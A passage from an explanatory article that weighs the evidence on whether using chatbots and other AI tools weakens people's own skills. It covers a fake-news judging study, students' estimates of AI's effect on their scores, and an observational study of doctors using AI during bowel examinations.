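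Some participants thought otherwise. From their written answers, the researchers classed 18 of the 67 (about a quarter) as having started out sceptical of the chatbot and come to feel that it was teaching them. They classed another 14 (about a fifth) as having drifted from judging for themselves to accepting what the chatbot told them. One person wrote that the chatbot had checked the stories, "so I was fairly passive in this process".

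These groups are less clear-cut than the percentages suggest. The paper uses the same quote from one participant, about being passive, as an example of both growing dependence on the AI and growing scepticism about it. It also reports the decline in accuracy only for all 67 people, so it doesn't show that the people who felt they were improving were getting worse. People can sometimes judge the effect of AI quite well. In Contractor and Reyes' study, students who had been allowed to use AI guessed on average that it had raised their scores by about 4 points, close to the 5 points it added a week later. Students who hadn't been allowed to use it guessed that it would have added 25.

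The chatbot in the news study sometimes asked people guiding questions instead of telling them the answer. People who were asked more of these questions did slightly worse while they had the chatbot and better on new fakes afterwards, which fits what Bastani and colleagues found with hints. But the researchers looked at 21 conversational strategies, and the link with later accuracy was only just statistically significant. With that many comparisons, one or two such results are likely to occur by chance.

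The closest thing to evidence of a lost skill comes from medicine, and it doesn't involve chatbots. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors who had begun to use AI that points out suspicious growths during bowel examinations. Afterwards, the doctors seemed to find fewer growths without the AI than they had before. They were already skilled, so a lack of early practice can't explain the decline. But the researchers observed ordinary clinics and didn't assign doctors at random, so something else may have changed at the same time. Watching a screen for an AI's signals all day is also quite different from asking ChatGPT a few questions.

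Nobody has followed chatbot users for long enough to settle whether they lose skills in this way. *The calculator analogy*, a paper on language models in education, notes that there are still no studies of their long-term effects. The daily users Farhat interviewed believed their thinking had weakened, but no one had tested them before they started using chatbots. To find out whether such users are right, researchers would need to test them now, have some of them stop for several months, and then test everyone again. If only those who stopped got better at working alone, that would show that regular use had been holding them back and that they could recover.
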